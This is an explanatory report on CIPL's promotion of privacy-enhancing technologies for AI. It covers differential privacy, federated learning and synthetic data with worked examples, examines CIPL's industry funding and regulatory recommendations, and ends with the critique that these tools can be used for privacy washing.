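# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership on privacy-enhancing technologies for AI and data use

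## What CIPL is and what it has published on privacy technologies

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a think tank on privacy and data policy with offices in Washington, Brussels and London. It grew out of the law firm Hunton, and large companies fund its work. Since 2023 CIPL has promoted a group of techniques called privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). It argues that PETs let organisations train AI systems and share data while revealing little about the people in the data, and that regulators should therefore reward their use. How far this argument holds depends partly on what the techniques can do and partly on the law, above all on when the law stops treating information as being about a person.

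### The organisation and its members

According to CIPL's *Who We Are* page, "leading companies and Hunton" founded the centre in 2001. The copyright line on CIPL's 2026 website still places it "at Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP", the firm's longer name, and Hunton's web domain hosts forms for CIPL events and membership enquiries. A 2025 membership page describes CIPL's work as "funded by our members and subsidized by Hunton Andrews Kurth LLP". The current account of the organisation mentions members' support but not a subsidy, so it is unclear how much the firm still contributes.

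CIPL now has more than 80 member companies and project supporters. The 2025 list includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, along with banks such as JP Morgan Chase, drug companies such as AstraZeneca, and firms whose business is personal data, such as Acxiom, LiveRamp and ZoomInfo.

CIPL advertises membership as "a direct pathway to influence global data policy". Its *Tailored Membership for Meaningful Impact* offers companies at the advisory level a central part in setting the policy agenda and the chance to co-create white papers and recommendations. CIPL also lists the chance to help shape its responses to public consultations among the benefits. Companies that would save money if regulators took CIPL's advice can therefore help to write that advice. This does not make CIPL's arguments wrong, but evidence from outside the membership deserves extra weight.

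Most of CIPL's output draws on the idea of organisational accountability, which CIPL described in a 2021 press release as perhaps its best-known work. On this view, an organisation should run an internal privacy programme suited to the risks of its data use and be able to show a regulator that the programme works. CIPL treats investment in PETs as one way to show this.

### Terms from law and engineering

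The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the law most relevant to the argument. It covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. This includes names, and also a phone's location history if someone could trace it to the owner. The law firm SKW Schwarz's briefing *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) notes that the regulation doesn't cover anonymous information. Data counts as anonymised when nobody can identify a person in it by means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. This test has large financial consequences, because a company whose data passes no longer needs a legal basis for each use of the data and can send it abroad freely.

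Data is pseudonymised if someone can tie it to a person only by using additional information kept separately. Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes and separately stores the list that matches codes to names. The hospital can restore the names, so the records remain personal data for the hospital. It is less clear whether they are personal data for a laboratory that receives the coded records but has no access to the list. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on anonymisation on July 7, 2026. Under the draft, the same dataset can be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

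The subtitle of CIPL's second white paper refers to two further duties in the GDPR. Privacy by design requires an organisation to build data protection into a product or process from the start. Privacy by default requires the initial settings to use only the data needed for each purpose, so that people are protected even if they never change them.

PETs have no agreed definition. CIPL's *Privacy-Enhancing and Privacy-Preserving Technologies* (2023), the first of the two white papers, uses the term for tools that protect people while an organisation is using their data and that keep at least some of the data's informational value. It excludes software that delivers privacy notices or records consent. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose guidance CIPL cites, uses a broader definition that includes technologies that "empower" people. The ICO also distinguishes input privacy,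 which limits who can see the raw data, from output privacy, which limits what anyone can infer from the results. This distinction is useful for checking claims about PETs, because a tool can provide strong protection of one kind and none of the other.

CIPL sorts the technologies into three groups. Cryptographic tools keep data hidden while it is in use:

- Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, so a cloud provider can process records that it cannot read.
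- Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs, often by splitting each input into shares that are useless alone.
- A trusted execution environment is an isolated area within a computing system; applications outside it cannot read the data inside, and a remote user can verify that it meets the security conditions they set.
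- A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true, for example that a customer is over 18, without disclosing the data behind it.

These mostly provide input privacy. CIPL acknowledges in a footnote that homomorphic encryption keeps data encrypted throughout the computation, but that the result may still disclose something about the data.

Distributed analytics tools process data at its source. CIPL's example is federated learning, in which the holders of the data send updates to a shared model and keep the raw records. The remaining group, pseudonymisation and anonymisation tools, contains differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what a result can reveal about any one person, and synthetic data, which is made up of artificial records that resemble real ones. Despite the group's name, a noisy statistic or an artificial record may not count as anonymised in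 law. CIPL says this depends on the parameters of the noise and on how carefully an organisation generates the records.

### Publications and events since 2023

CIPL released the first white paper on December 12, 2023. For 2024, CIPL's *Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs)* project page lists a webinar on paths to wider adoption and a roundtable for the centre's Financial Services Working Group on how PETs apply in finance and the difficulties particular to that sector. CIPL has also issued a short guide to the uses, benefits and limitations of each tool.

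CIPL became more active in 2025. On February 27 it sent the EDPB a response on a separate set of draft guidelines, about pseudonymisation. CIPL's *Response to the European Data Protection Board’s Public Consultation on Draft Guidelines* (2025) argues that pseudonymisation plays a vital role because it reduces the risk of exposing personal data to outsiders. On March 25 CIPL published its second white paper, *Privacy-Enhancing and Privacy-Preserving Technologies in AI* (2025), which follows the AI life cycle from sourcing data to deploying a model. It also puts more weight on PETs as "business enablers", tools that open up data which companies and public bodies could not otherwise obtain or share. On April 29 CIPL held a 90-minute webinar, *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) in AI* (2025).

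The paper is part of a larger programme, and CIPL's *A Year in Review* (2025) lists it as one of twelve key papers of the year. Others cover the legal grounds for training AI on personal data, a flexible reading of the duty to minimise data, and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programmes for testing a technology with a regulator's guidance. By then CIPL's staff included an analyst for PETs and emerging technologies.

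CIPL then took the paper to conferences of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. CIPL's president, Bojana Bellamy, appeared at IAPP's *Privacy by Design and Default in AI* (2025) in Singapore on July 10, with speakers from Mastercard, the OECD and the Singaporean regulator IMDA. A CIPL manager moderated IAPP's *AI’s Best Friend* (2025) in San Diego on October 31, with panellists from Google, Apple and the research company CableLabs. Two more panels followed in 2026. IAPP's *Privacy by Design and Default in AI* (2026), in London on February 26, included speakers from Google, the PET supplier Duality and the ICO. IAPP's *AI’s Best Friend* (2026), in Washington on March 31, included speakers from Google, Apple and Duality. None of the four panels included a consumer or civil-liberties group.

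CIPL and the engineers' association IEEE held a roundtable on privacy engineering, with a session on PETs, and published the takeaways in November 2025 as *Privacy Engineering*. The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and Consumer Reports took part alongside companies and universities.

CIPL's latest listed work on PETs is a 2026 roundtable on PETs and pseudonymisation, where the researcher Khaled El Emam worked through case studies with the participants. The consultation responses it lists for May and June 2026 are about children online in Britain and Australia.

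### How CIPL made the 2023 paper

The first white paper, which took a year to produce, contains CIPL's main evidence on how organisations use PETs. CIPL interviewed organisations that build or deploy the tools, sent them written questionnaires, and read the existing research and regulatory guidance. The paper names thirteen CIPL members. Most are technology companies: Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, TikTok and Amazon, whose cloud division counts as a separate member. The others are the payments company Mastercard, the Spanish telecoms operator Telefónica, the delivery service DoorDash and ZoomInfo, which sells business data. Four specialist suppliers, Duality, Enveil, Scuba Analytics and Truata, also contributed. Bellamy's foreword also mentions interviews with experts and regulators, but the account of the method names only companies.

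The paper includes 24 case studies, which CIPL took from participants or from public sources, though the two overlap. The first six concern homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation. One of these relies on information from an unnamed participant, and the other five cite web pages on which IBM, Microsoft, Google or Duality describe their own technology. The unnamed participant's case is the most striking. A government agency wanted to know whether people on terrorism watchlists were moving money. It encrypted its query, a bank ran the encrypted query on its own database, and the agency decrypted the answer. The bank never learned which customers were under investigation, and the agency saw nothing about anyone else. The case is an excellent illustration of what the cryptography makes possible, but CIPL names neither the agency nor the country, so outsiders cannot check how well the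 system worked or how often the agency used it.

Research of this kind can establish why companies say they adopt PETs and what gets in their way. The people CIPL asked were well placed to know, and some of what they reported was unfavorable to the technology, such as high costs and disappointing accuracy. The research cannot show how common adoption is, because CIPL recruited participants from among its own members and firms that sell PETs. Its chapter on adoption also does not state how many participants cited each motive or barrier.

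It also cannot show that people's privacy improved. CIPL asked how organisations judge whether a PET has succeeded. They may consider a product's usage and customer feedback, whether the tool worked as intended, whether it made engineers' work easier, and whether it lowered legal exposure. Checking whether the tool worked as intended comes closest to testing privacy, but CIPL reports no measurements of this, such as the results of attempts to re-identify people before and after a PET was used.

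### Why companies adopt PETs, and what stops them

CIPL found that large technology companies with a lot of data adopted PETs early, while many other organisations were still deciding whether to use them. Companies told CIPL that they wanted to collect and expose less personal data, comply with a growing number of privacy laws and make stolen data useless to hackers. They also wanted to move data between their own departments and satisfy customers who would pool data with other firms only if it stayed private. Privacy and data-strategy teams often looked for suitable uses across the company, although product teams sometimes proposed a PET to improve their own product. Before going ahead, organisations weighed the effort and expense against competing projects.

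CIPL puts poor understanding first among the obstacles. It found this problem among business leaders, regulators, customers and companies' own staff, and noted that engineers and policy specialists often mean different things by "privacy". Cost is another recurring obstacle, especially for small firms, though prices vary widely between tools and were falling. Complexity is also an obstacle. Older systems may need modifying before they can read encrypted or anonymised data, and fully homomorphic encryption remained slow on images and large language models.

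Some PETs also reduce the detail that makes data useful, so each organisation has to find its own balance between privacy and usefulness. Technical standards existed for homomorphic encryption, but differential privacy was at an earlier stage, and buyers had little basis for judging whether a product was sound.

Two years later, participants in the roundtable that CIPL and IEEE held still described cost as a key barrier, even as many PETs became cheaper to run at scale. They reported that adding PETs to old systems is difficult, that some of the tools make it hard to produce high-performing models, and that good synthetic data may cost more than a small company can afford. This is at best partial confirmation of the 2023 paper's findings, because six of the thirteen members named in that paper also attended the roundtable. Participants also said that business confidentiality sometimes prevents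 companies from discussing their PETs in public. The published cases therefore come from firms that were able and willing to discuss them, and probably include few failed projects.

CIPL gives the most attention to the remaining barrier, legal uncertainty. It found that regulators had shown plenty of interest in PETs but had offered little guidance on which legal obligations the tools could satisfy, and that companies saw little reason to spend money without knowing what they would get for it. CIPL asks how many organisations would adopt PETs if regulators had confirmed that data sufficiently anonymised with them is no longer personal data. The interviews make it credible that some would, but they don't show how many, and CIPL gives no estimate.

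## How CIPL presents differential privacy, federated learning and synthetic data for AI

CIPL's case that privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) work for AI starts with a shortage of usable data. Privacy law may stop a hospital from sending patient records abroad, a bank will not show its customers' transactions to a competitor, and a collection of medical images may cost too much to move. CIPL argues that PETs let organisations learn from data like this while exposing less of it.

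At IAPP's London panel in February 2026, the PET supplier Duality described how this could work for rare diseases. No single country has enough patients for good research. Duality's system lets each medical centre analyse its own records and combines only encrypted results. According to Duality, legal and compliance teams approved one such project in about six weeks, and pooling the patients greatly reduced statistical error. Its slides contain no figure for the reduction and no typical approval time for comparison.

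CIPL's 2025 paper applies the argument to each stage of the AI life cycle. Amin, Critides and colleagues match tools to stages in a similar way in *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI*. Federated learning reduces how much data a developer has to collect. Differential privacy during training makes a model less likely to memorise someone's record and repeat it. Once the model is in use, the developer can run it on the customer's phone or in a trusted execution environment, so fewer people can see what the customer types.

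Amin and colleagues, who work for a CIPL member, also dispute the usual way of measuring the drawbacks of PETs. Engineers tend to compare a product that uses a PET with one that has no privacy protection, which no responsible company would release. This is the strongest part of the case. If hospitals would otherwise share nothing, a somewhat less accurate model trained on all their records is still a gain. But patients whose records would have stayed in the hospital then face a small new risk, because PETs reduce exposure only when the organisation would otherwise have used the data with weaker protection.

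The OECD, which is outside the industry, also supports the general argument. In *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025), it found that PETs can reduce the need to collect more data and make data-sharing partnerships easier. CIPL qualifies its support with advice for organisations that deploy PETs. According to Hunton's (2025) summary of CIPL's 2025 paper, they should check that PETs leave the data useful, explain the tools to the people affected and make sure those people can still exercise their legal rights. CIPL also warns that PETs for AI can need a lot of computing power.

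### Differential privacy

CIPL's summary table describes differential privacy as preventing the identification of any individual's data. Elsewhere CIPL says, more accurately, that the technique measures and manages the risk of a leak but can't remove it. Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes an extra person. A randomised procedure A is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

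P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The symbol ε is epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1, adding or removing one person can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely. At 1 the factor is 2.72, and at 10 it is about 22,000.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1, so the hospital can satisfy differential privacy by adding a random number from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and tails on both sides. If the hospital publishes the number 4 at an epsilon of 1, the probability density of that result is 0.18 if the true count was 3 and 0.07 if it was 2. The ratio between the unrounded densities is about 2.72, the most that differential privacy allows at this epsilon. An outsider who sees the result learns a little about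 whether the third patient is in the data, but can't be sure.

The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε, which is about 1.4 at an epsilon of 1 and 14 at an epsilon of 0.1. An error of 14 hardly matters in a count of 1,000 patients but makes a count of 20 useless.

Epsilons add up when an analyst asks several questions about the same people, so five counts at 0.1 each total 0.5. They add up because repeated answers reveal more. Someone who asked for the same count 100 times at an epsilon of 1, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and reduce the error from 1.4 to 0.14. The total epsilon would then be 100, leaving the guarantee meaningless. CIPL presents the ability to track accumulated risk as a main advantage of differential privacy, and suggests limiting the number of questions each user can ask.

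The guarantee also does not cover everything an analysis reveals. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may then raise a smoker's premium. This harms the smoker equally whether or not he took part in the study, so differential privacy does not prevent it.

CIPL acknowledges that differential privacy works poorly for small counts, but one of its remedies is mistaken. It recommends local differential privacy, in which people add noise to their own data before sending it, "so minimal noise is added". But a few pages earlier, CIPL says that the local form needs more noise than the central form, in which a trusted server collects the true data and adds noise once.

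In the local form of differential privacy, each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so they don't have to trust the server. If 10,000 people each add Laplace noise at an epsilon of 1, the standard deviation of the total is √10,000 × 1.4, or about 141, compared with only 1.4 if a central server adds the noise. If 20 of the 10,000 people have a rare disease, the local noise is about seven times the count. Even in a group of only 20 people, the local form gives an error of 6.3. A better local method is to have each person flip a coin, answer truthfully on heads, and give a random yes or no on tails. This has an epsilon of about 1.1, but its error for 10,000 people is still around 87.

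CIPL also suggests adjusting the noise to the sensitivity of the data and the question. But adding or removing one person changes a simple count by only 1, so reducing the noise further mostly means accepting a higher epsilon, and therefore weaker privacy. One of CIPL's own case studies describes a sounder approach, in which Google Maps doesn't publish how busy a place is if too few people have visited it.

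AI developers usually add the noise while they train a model. In ordinary training, a computer takes a batch of examples and calculates how each one would change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. It then averages these changes and applies the result. The private version shrinks any change that exceeds a set size (clipping), then adds random noise before updating the model. Clipping limits how much each example can affect the model, and the noise hides an effect of that size. Larger batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples, so it distorts the update less. Clipping also makes the model slower to learn from unusual examples, which helps protect the people they describe but makes the model less accurate about them.

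Developers also have to choose whether the guarantee protects one record, one document or everything a person contributed. If one person supplied ten records, an epsilon of 1 per record allows a total epsilon of 10 for that person. A low epsilon per record can therefore still mean weak protection for people who appear often in the data.

### Federated learning

In the usual form of federated learning, a central server sends a copy of a model to each participant. The participants train it on their own data and return the changes. Imagine a model with a single parameter. One hospital trains on 100 records and finds that the parameter should rise by 0.2. Another trains on 300 records and arrives at 0.6. The server gives each hospital weight in proportion to its records:

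(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

The server raises the parameter by 0.5, sends out the new model and begins another round. Real models have millions or billions of parameters, but the procedure is the same. CIPL also describes a version without a server, in which participants exchange updates directly.

The raw records never leave the hospitals, so hackers have no central store to steal. CIPL also notes several drawbacks. Participants with more data skew the model towards their own patients or customers, although researchers have found ways to give smaller participants more weight. If the server prioritises devices that respond quickly, owners of expensive phones will have more influence. Every round of training also uses bandwidth. At two bytes per parameter, an uncompressed update to a billion-parameter model is two gigabytes, which is manageable for a hospital but not for most phones.

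The more serious limitation is that updates can leak the data that produced them. A keyboard model, for instance, has parameters tied to particular words. If a phone's update changes the parameters for the name of an HIV drug, the server can guess that the owner typed it. CIPL cites research in which comparing a model before and after an update revealed information about the training data.

Secure aggregation addresses this by letting the server calculate the total without seeing any single update. Karmitsa and colleagues illustrate the idea with two coordinators who do not share what they receive. Suppose one hospital's number is 7, another's is 5, and all sums wrap around at 1,000. The first hospital sends a random number, 412, to one coordinator and 595 to the other, since 412 + 595 wraps around to 7. The second hospital sends 880 and 125, which wrap around to 5. Each coordinator sees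 only random-looking numbers, but their totals, 292 and 720, combine to give the correct sum of 12.

The sum can still reveal information about a participant. If only two hospitals take part in a round, either one can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's. Even with thousands of participants, the finished model may have memorised a rare phrase from one of them. CIPL therefore recommends adding differential privacy.

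CIPL's case study of next-word prediction, based on a 2022 Google blog post, combines federated learning with differential privacy. Each phone trains the prediction model on what its owner types and sends back only an update. Random noise added during training ensures that the predictions would hardly change if any one phone's data were missing. Federated learning keeps the typed text away from Google, and differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the model, which millions of people use. The example is convincing because neither tool would do both jobs. But CIPL doesn't state the epsilon, so readers can't tell how strong the protection was, and it gives no figures for how much the predictions improved.

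Removing a participant's influence on the model is difficult once training has begun. If a hospital leaves after the tenth round, the other hospitals' later updates all build on a model it helped to shape. Subtracting its updates would not undo this, and secure aggregation, if used, would have hidden those individual updates from the server. According to CIPL, the remaining participants have to retrain the model from the beginning to remove the data without damaging the model, though researchers are looking for more efficient methods. Differential privacy reduces the problem by limiting each participant's influence.

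### Synthetic data

An organisation usually makes synthetic data by fitting a model to real records and drawing artificial records from that model. CIPL distinguishes partially synthetic data, which replaces only selected sensitive values, from fully synthetic data, which contains no real values. If a hospital replaces its patients' incomes but leaves their ages, postcodes and diagnoses unchanged, a neighbour who knows a patient's age and postcode may still find that patient's row and read the diagnosis.

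CIPL says fully synthetic data gives the stronger privacy protection of the two. The comparison is true but can mislead. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call it a dangerous misconception that synthetic data is private by nature, because generators can memorise real records and produce near-copies of them. The risk is greatest for unusual people. If a dataset includes one 104-year-old with a rare disease, the generator can learn that combination only from her record, so an artificial patient who shares it more or less describes her. CIPL recognises the problem with outliers and again recommends differential privacy.

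The simplest way to add differential privacy to synthetic data is to clip gradients and add noise to them while training the generator. Any calculation on the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the original guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the real data. The organisation can therefore draw a million records from the generator without raising epsilon, and analysts can run any number of queries on them. Ponomareva and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, also point out that staff can read, label and filter the synthetic records, and that the organisation can lock away or delete the generator to prevent attacks on it.

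CIPL's human-trafficking case study uses this combination. A research institute had case records that were too sensitive to release, so it generated artificial records that kept the statistical patterns of the originals, with differential privacy as further protection. The institute could then publish data on victims and on how they described the perpetrators. Of CIPL's examples, this one best fits the argument about unavailable data, because the realistic alternative was to publish much less. However, CIPL doesn't report the epsilon or compare the artificial data with the real data. Common patterns in such a dataset are more reliable than rare ones, because noise distorts small groups the most.

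This limitation makes another of CIPL's examples less persuasive. A health insurer used synthetic records to train AI to spot fraudulent claims and other irregularities, which are unusual by nature. Karmitsa and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to detect outliers accurately under standard differential privacy while keeping meaningful privacy. CIPL does not say whether the insurer used differential privacy. If it did, the added noise may have hidden some of the fraud. If it did not, the synthetic data may have reproduced the records of unusual patients. CIPL also warns that synthetic data copies errors and biases from the original records and may omit some of their detail.

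### How well the methods now work for language models

In 2023 CIPL reported that organisations sometimes struggled to adapt PETs to large language models because of the amount of data and computing power involved. Researchers have since made progress. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters, trained with differential privacy from start to finish at an epsilon of 2. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 specialised chips, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch.

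To test for memorisation, the team gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of roughly a million samples of training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, whereas every version of Gemma that Google had trained without differential privacy showed some. But the privacy guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person, and it treats repeated sequences as separate. If a passage about someone occurs in seven sequences, the limit on its combined influence rises from an epsilon of 2 to 14. The team said their sampling could include a document up to seven times, although fewer than three was typical.

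The model is also much less capable than a non-private one. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%. A Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 40%, and a slightly larger version of GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6%. Sinha and colleagues estimate that private training produces models about as useful as non-private ones from five years earlier.

A cheaper option is to take a model already trained on public text and use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, the further training on sensitive data. Sinha and colleagues point out that this leaves everyone in the original training data unprotected. Fine-tuning this way also reduces accuracy. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model, GPT-J, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including articles on AI and science created after the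 model's original training. They then asked the model to write those articles and used software to check what share of its claims the real articles supported.

| Version of GPT-J | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without differential privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned at epsilon 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
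| Fine-tuned at epsilon 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning added to the model's knowledge of both subjects. With differential privacy, most of that gain disappeared, and at an epsilon of 8 there was no gain on AI. The differences are modest, and the one between ordinary fine-tuning and an epsilon of 16 on AI was not statistically significant. Human reviewers saw a larger gap. Among the better articles on AI, they found that the source supported 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. Private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage the model's existing knowledge.

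Differential privacy should cause some loss of accuracy, since it hides facts that appear in only one document. But Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models often generated false information in place of facts they had not learned. A private model learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data, and under the stricter settings even frequent repetition was not enough. The epsilons were also high, so accuracy suffered even where the formal guarantee was weak. An epsilon of 8 allows one text sequence to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely.

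Ponomareva and colleagues instead favour using a private generator to write synthetic text, then training a larger model on that text by ordinary means. This avoids the expense of training the larger model privately, and it can be used with models too big to train that way. It suits tasks in which the developer wants to know how people phrase their requests or what they ask about. The findings on invented facts suggest more caution with medical notes, because such a generator may write fluent notes with false details, which the larger model would then learn.

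## What CIPL asked regulators to do, and the objections

PETs cost money and often reduce accuracy, and companies are unsure which legal duties the tools satisfy. CIPL wants regulators to make PETs more worthwhile for companies to use. It made four recommendations in 2023 and eight in 2025.

### The recommendations of 2023 and 2025

In 2023 CIPL asked regulators for guidance on how PETs relate to specific legal duties, and for incentives such as safe harbours, which shield an organisation from liability if it meets stated conditions. CIPL predicted that these measures would lead companies to invest more in PET research.

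CIPL also recommended better education. It said suppliers should provide evidence that their tools work, buyers should learn which tools suit which tasks, and the public should understand how PETs protect their data. It wanted industry standards so that tools from different suppliers could work together and buyers could expect a basic level of quality. Finally, it asked regulators to recognise PETs as evidence of accountability.

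The 2025 recommendations, as Hunton summarises them, divide the work more clearly:

| Who should act | Recommendation in 2025 | Closest request in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Publish clearer, more practical guidance on PETs in AI | Guidance on PETs and legal duties |
| Regulators | Judge by risk whether a PET anonymises data | The same request |
| Regulators | Encourage dialogue, research and experiments in sandboxes | None |
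| Organisations deploying PETs | Explain the tools to customers and to the people in the data | Education for the public |
| Organisations deploying PETs | Give people clear ways to exercise their legal rights | None |
| Organisations deploying PETs | Balance privacy against the usefulness of the data | Education for businesses on the limits of PETs |
| Policymakers and industry together | Meet the demand for computing power | None |
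| Everyone involved | Weigh all the benefits of PETs, including trust and data sharing | Evidence of the tools' value |

In 2023 CIPL praised Singapore's regulatory sandbox as promising but did not ask other countries to set one up. By 2025 it wanted regulators to encourage experiments in sandboxes. Later that year, in a paper on sandboxes under the EU's AI Act, CIPL (2025) advised regulators to clearly define a sandbox's objectives and proposed outputs.

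CIPL also changed its view of computing power. In its 2023 paper, it mostly relied on better hardware and algorithms to bring costs down. In its 2025 paper, it treated the shortage of computing power as a problem for governments and industry to solve.

The new duties for deployers are the most useful addition for the public. In 2023 CIPL said that people needed to understand PETs better but did not say who should explain them. It now gives that job to the organisation using the tool. The recommendation on legal rights addresses a side effect of PETs, which may alter data so much that a company struggles to find a person's records when they ask for a copy.

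Safe harbours and industry standards do not appear among the eight recommendations in Hunton's summary, although CIPL still wants regulators to create incentives.

### How each incentive would change a company's decision

Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of a privacy failure that would cost it €20 million in fines and compensation. Its expected loss is €1 million. A good PET would cut the chance to 2%, saving the company €600,000 on average, but it costs €800,000, so the company doesn't buy it.

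Guidance could change that. Suppose the PET would also save €500,000 in compliance work if the regulator accepted that it fulfils a certain legal duty. If the company puts the chance of acceptance at 30%, this adds only €150,000 to the expected benefit, and the PET still isn't worth its price. If the regulator confirms that it accepts the PET, the total benefit rises to €1.1 million and the company buys it. A refusal is also useful, because the company then knows not to count on the saving.

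A safe harbour is a stronger and more dangerous incentive. If using the PET removed all liability, the company would save the full €1 million and would buy the tool even without guidance. But €400,000 of that saving comes from the 2% chance of failure that remains, and the people whose data is used would bear that risk without compensation.

The company could also buy a badly configured PET for €100,000 that only cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 4.9%. Without a safe harbour, this saves just €20,000, so it is a waste of money. With a safe harbour for any company that uses a PET, the bad tool leaves the company €900,000 better off, compared with €200,000 for the good tool, so the company has a reason to buy the cheapest product that qualifies.

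CIPL's 2023 paper does not specify which liability a safe harbour would remove or what a company would have to prove, so it is unclear whether CIPL's version would have this flaw.

Recognising PETs as evidence of accountability is a milder incentive. A regulator might reduce a fine because the company had used a PET, but the company would still lose money if the tool failed, so it would have a reason to configure the tool properly. Standards would help buyers distinguish the €800,000 tool from the €100,000 one. A sandbox would let the company run a small trial and get the regulator's opinion before committing the full amount, and cheaper computing would lower the price.

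### Mandates and the legal basis for synthetic data

CIPL opposes any requirement to use a particular technology. It regards PETs as one of several ways to protect people, and thinks regulators should focus on the result. The tools' limits support this position. Requiring federated learning would not stop a model from memorising what people typed, and requiring differential privacy would make many small counts useless.

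But a safe harbour for companies that use PETs would also favour particular technologies, as a mandate would. A hospital that deletes records it no longer needs removes the risk of them leaking, yet it would get no protection. CIPL's argument against mandates therefore also supports rewarding measured results instead of the use of a tool.

CIPL's most specific legal proposal concerns synthetic data. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs a legal basis to generate artificial records from real ones, because doing so uses personal data. CIPL thinks legitimate interest may often be the best basis. It allows an organisation to use data without consent if its interests outweigh the risks to the people concerned. In a response to the French data protection authority, CIPL (2024) also supported legitimate interest over consent as the basis for developing AI.

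For health records and other sensitive data, however, legitimate interest is not enough. CIPL suggested in 2023 that regulators could revisit this interpretation so that more organisations could make synthetic data. The suggestion has some appeal because a hospital may expose patients less by generating artificial records than by sharing the originals, and asking every former patient for consent may be impossible.

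The legal part of the suggestion is weak, though. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or certain scientific research, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. Regulators cannot add it by reinterpreting the law, so CIPL would need to persuade legislators. The proposal also depends on the synthetic data being safe. If the generator copies the records of unusual patients, the hospital will have both used those records without consent and exposed them.

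CIPL has since broadened the argument in *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025), which recommends looking for alternatives to consent as the only legal basis for using sensitive data, and regulating sensitive uses of data instead of sensitive categories. It also recommends structured risk management and controls on the inputs and outputs of AI systems.

### What authorities have done

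Regulators had started on much of this before CIPL's first paper appeared in December 2023. Singapore's IMDA opened its PET sandbox in July 2022 to match companies that had data problems to suppliers that might solve them. In June 2023 the UK's ICO published final guidance on PETs, which links them to duties such as data minimisation and security. The same month, the ICO and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, began work on a way for organisations to compare the costs and benefits of PETs. The resulting *Cost-benefit awareness tool* is built around an example that uses federated learning.

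The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidelines on differential privacy on December 11, 2023, one day before CIPL's first paper. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, had given NIST this task. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), came out on March 6, 2025, about three weeks before CIPL's second paper.

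NIST's guidelines respond to a problem CIPL also identified, that buyers struggle to judge suppliers' claims. A supplier might promise, for example, that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. The guidelines include flow charts, interactive tools and sample code that show how different amounts of noise affect privacy and usefulness, but they do not set a minimum standard. Gary Howarth, a co-author, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy and usefulness, and that organisations must decide each time they use the technique.

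Singapore has done the most since 2023. IMDA proposed a PETs adoption guide based on lessons from the sandbox, with a tool to help companies match their problem to a proven solution and a checklist for implementing it. In July 2026, the country's data protection commission published a guide to federated learning, and IMDA added sandbox cases on health data, payments and financial data (White, 2026, *Singapore launches AI training data guidelines, expands PETs resources*). The commission also issued guidelines on personal data in generative AI, which still require companies to get consent for personal data that is not publicly accessible.

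None of this is evidence that CIPL influenced the authorities. The British and American projects began before its first paper, and CIPL itself reported in 2023 that Singapore planned to turn its sandbox lessons into guidelines and tools. The OECD also suggests that governments encourage PETs through guidance, sandboxes and support for research. A safe harbour would go much further than advice or supervised trials, because it would change who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

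### Privacy washing and surveillance

In March 2025, computer scientists, lawyers, regulators and people from industry and human-rights groups met at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to discuss how organisations misuse PETs. Their report, *PETs and AI* (De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, 2025), describes "privacy washing", in which an organisation uses PETs to appear to protect people while avoiding real accountability. It can do this by adding a PET to a system whose purpose is harmful, using one to hide a harmful design, or misleading people about what the tool does.

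The report's examples include Apple and Amazon. Apple proposed, then abandoned, a system that would have used PETs when scanning photos on people's phones as they uploaded them to iCloud. In 2021 Amazon remotely updated Echo and Ring devices in customers' homes so that other manufacturers' products could connect to Amazon's cloud through them. The resulting network, Sidewalk, covers 90% of the US population. Seda Gürses, a researcher at TU Delft, told the seminar that PETs let Amazon offer device owners narrow privacy guarantees while it expanded its infrastructure and raised new concerns about surveillance and competition.

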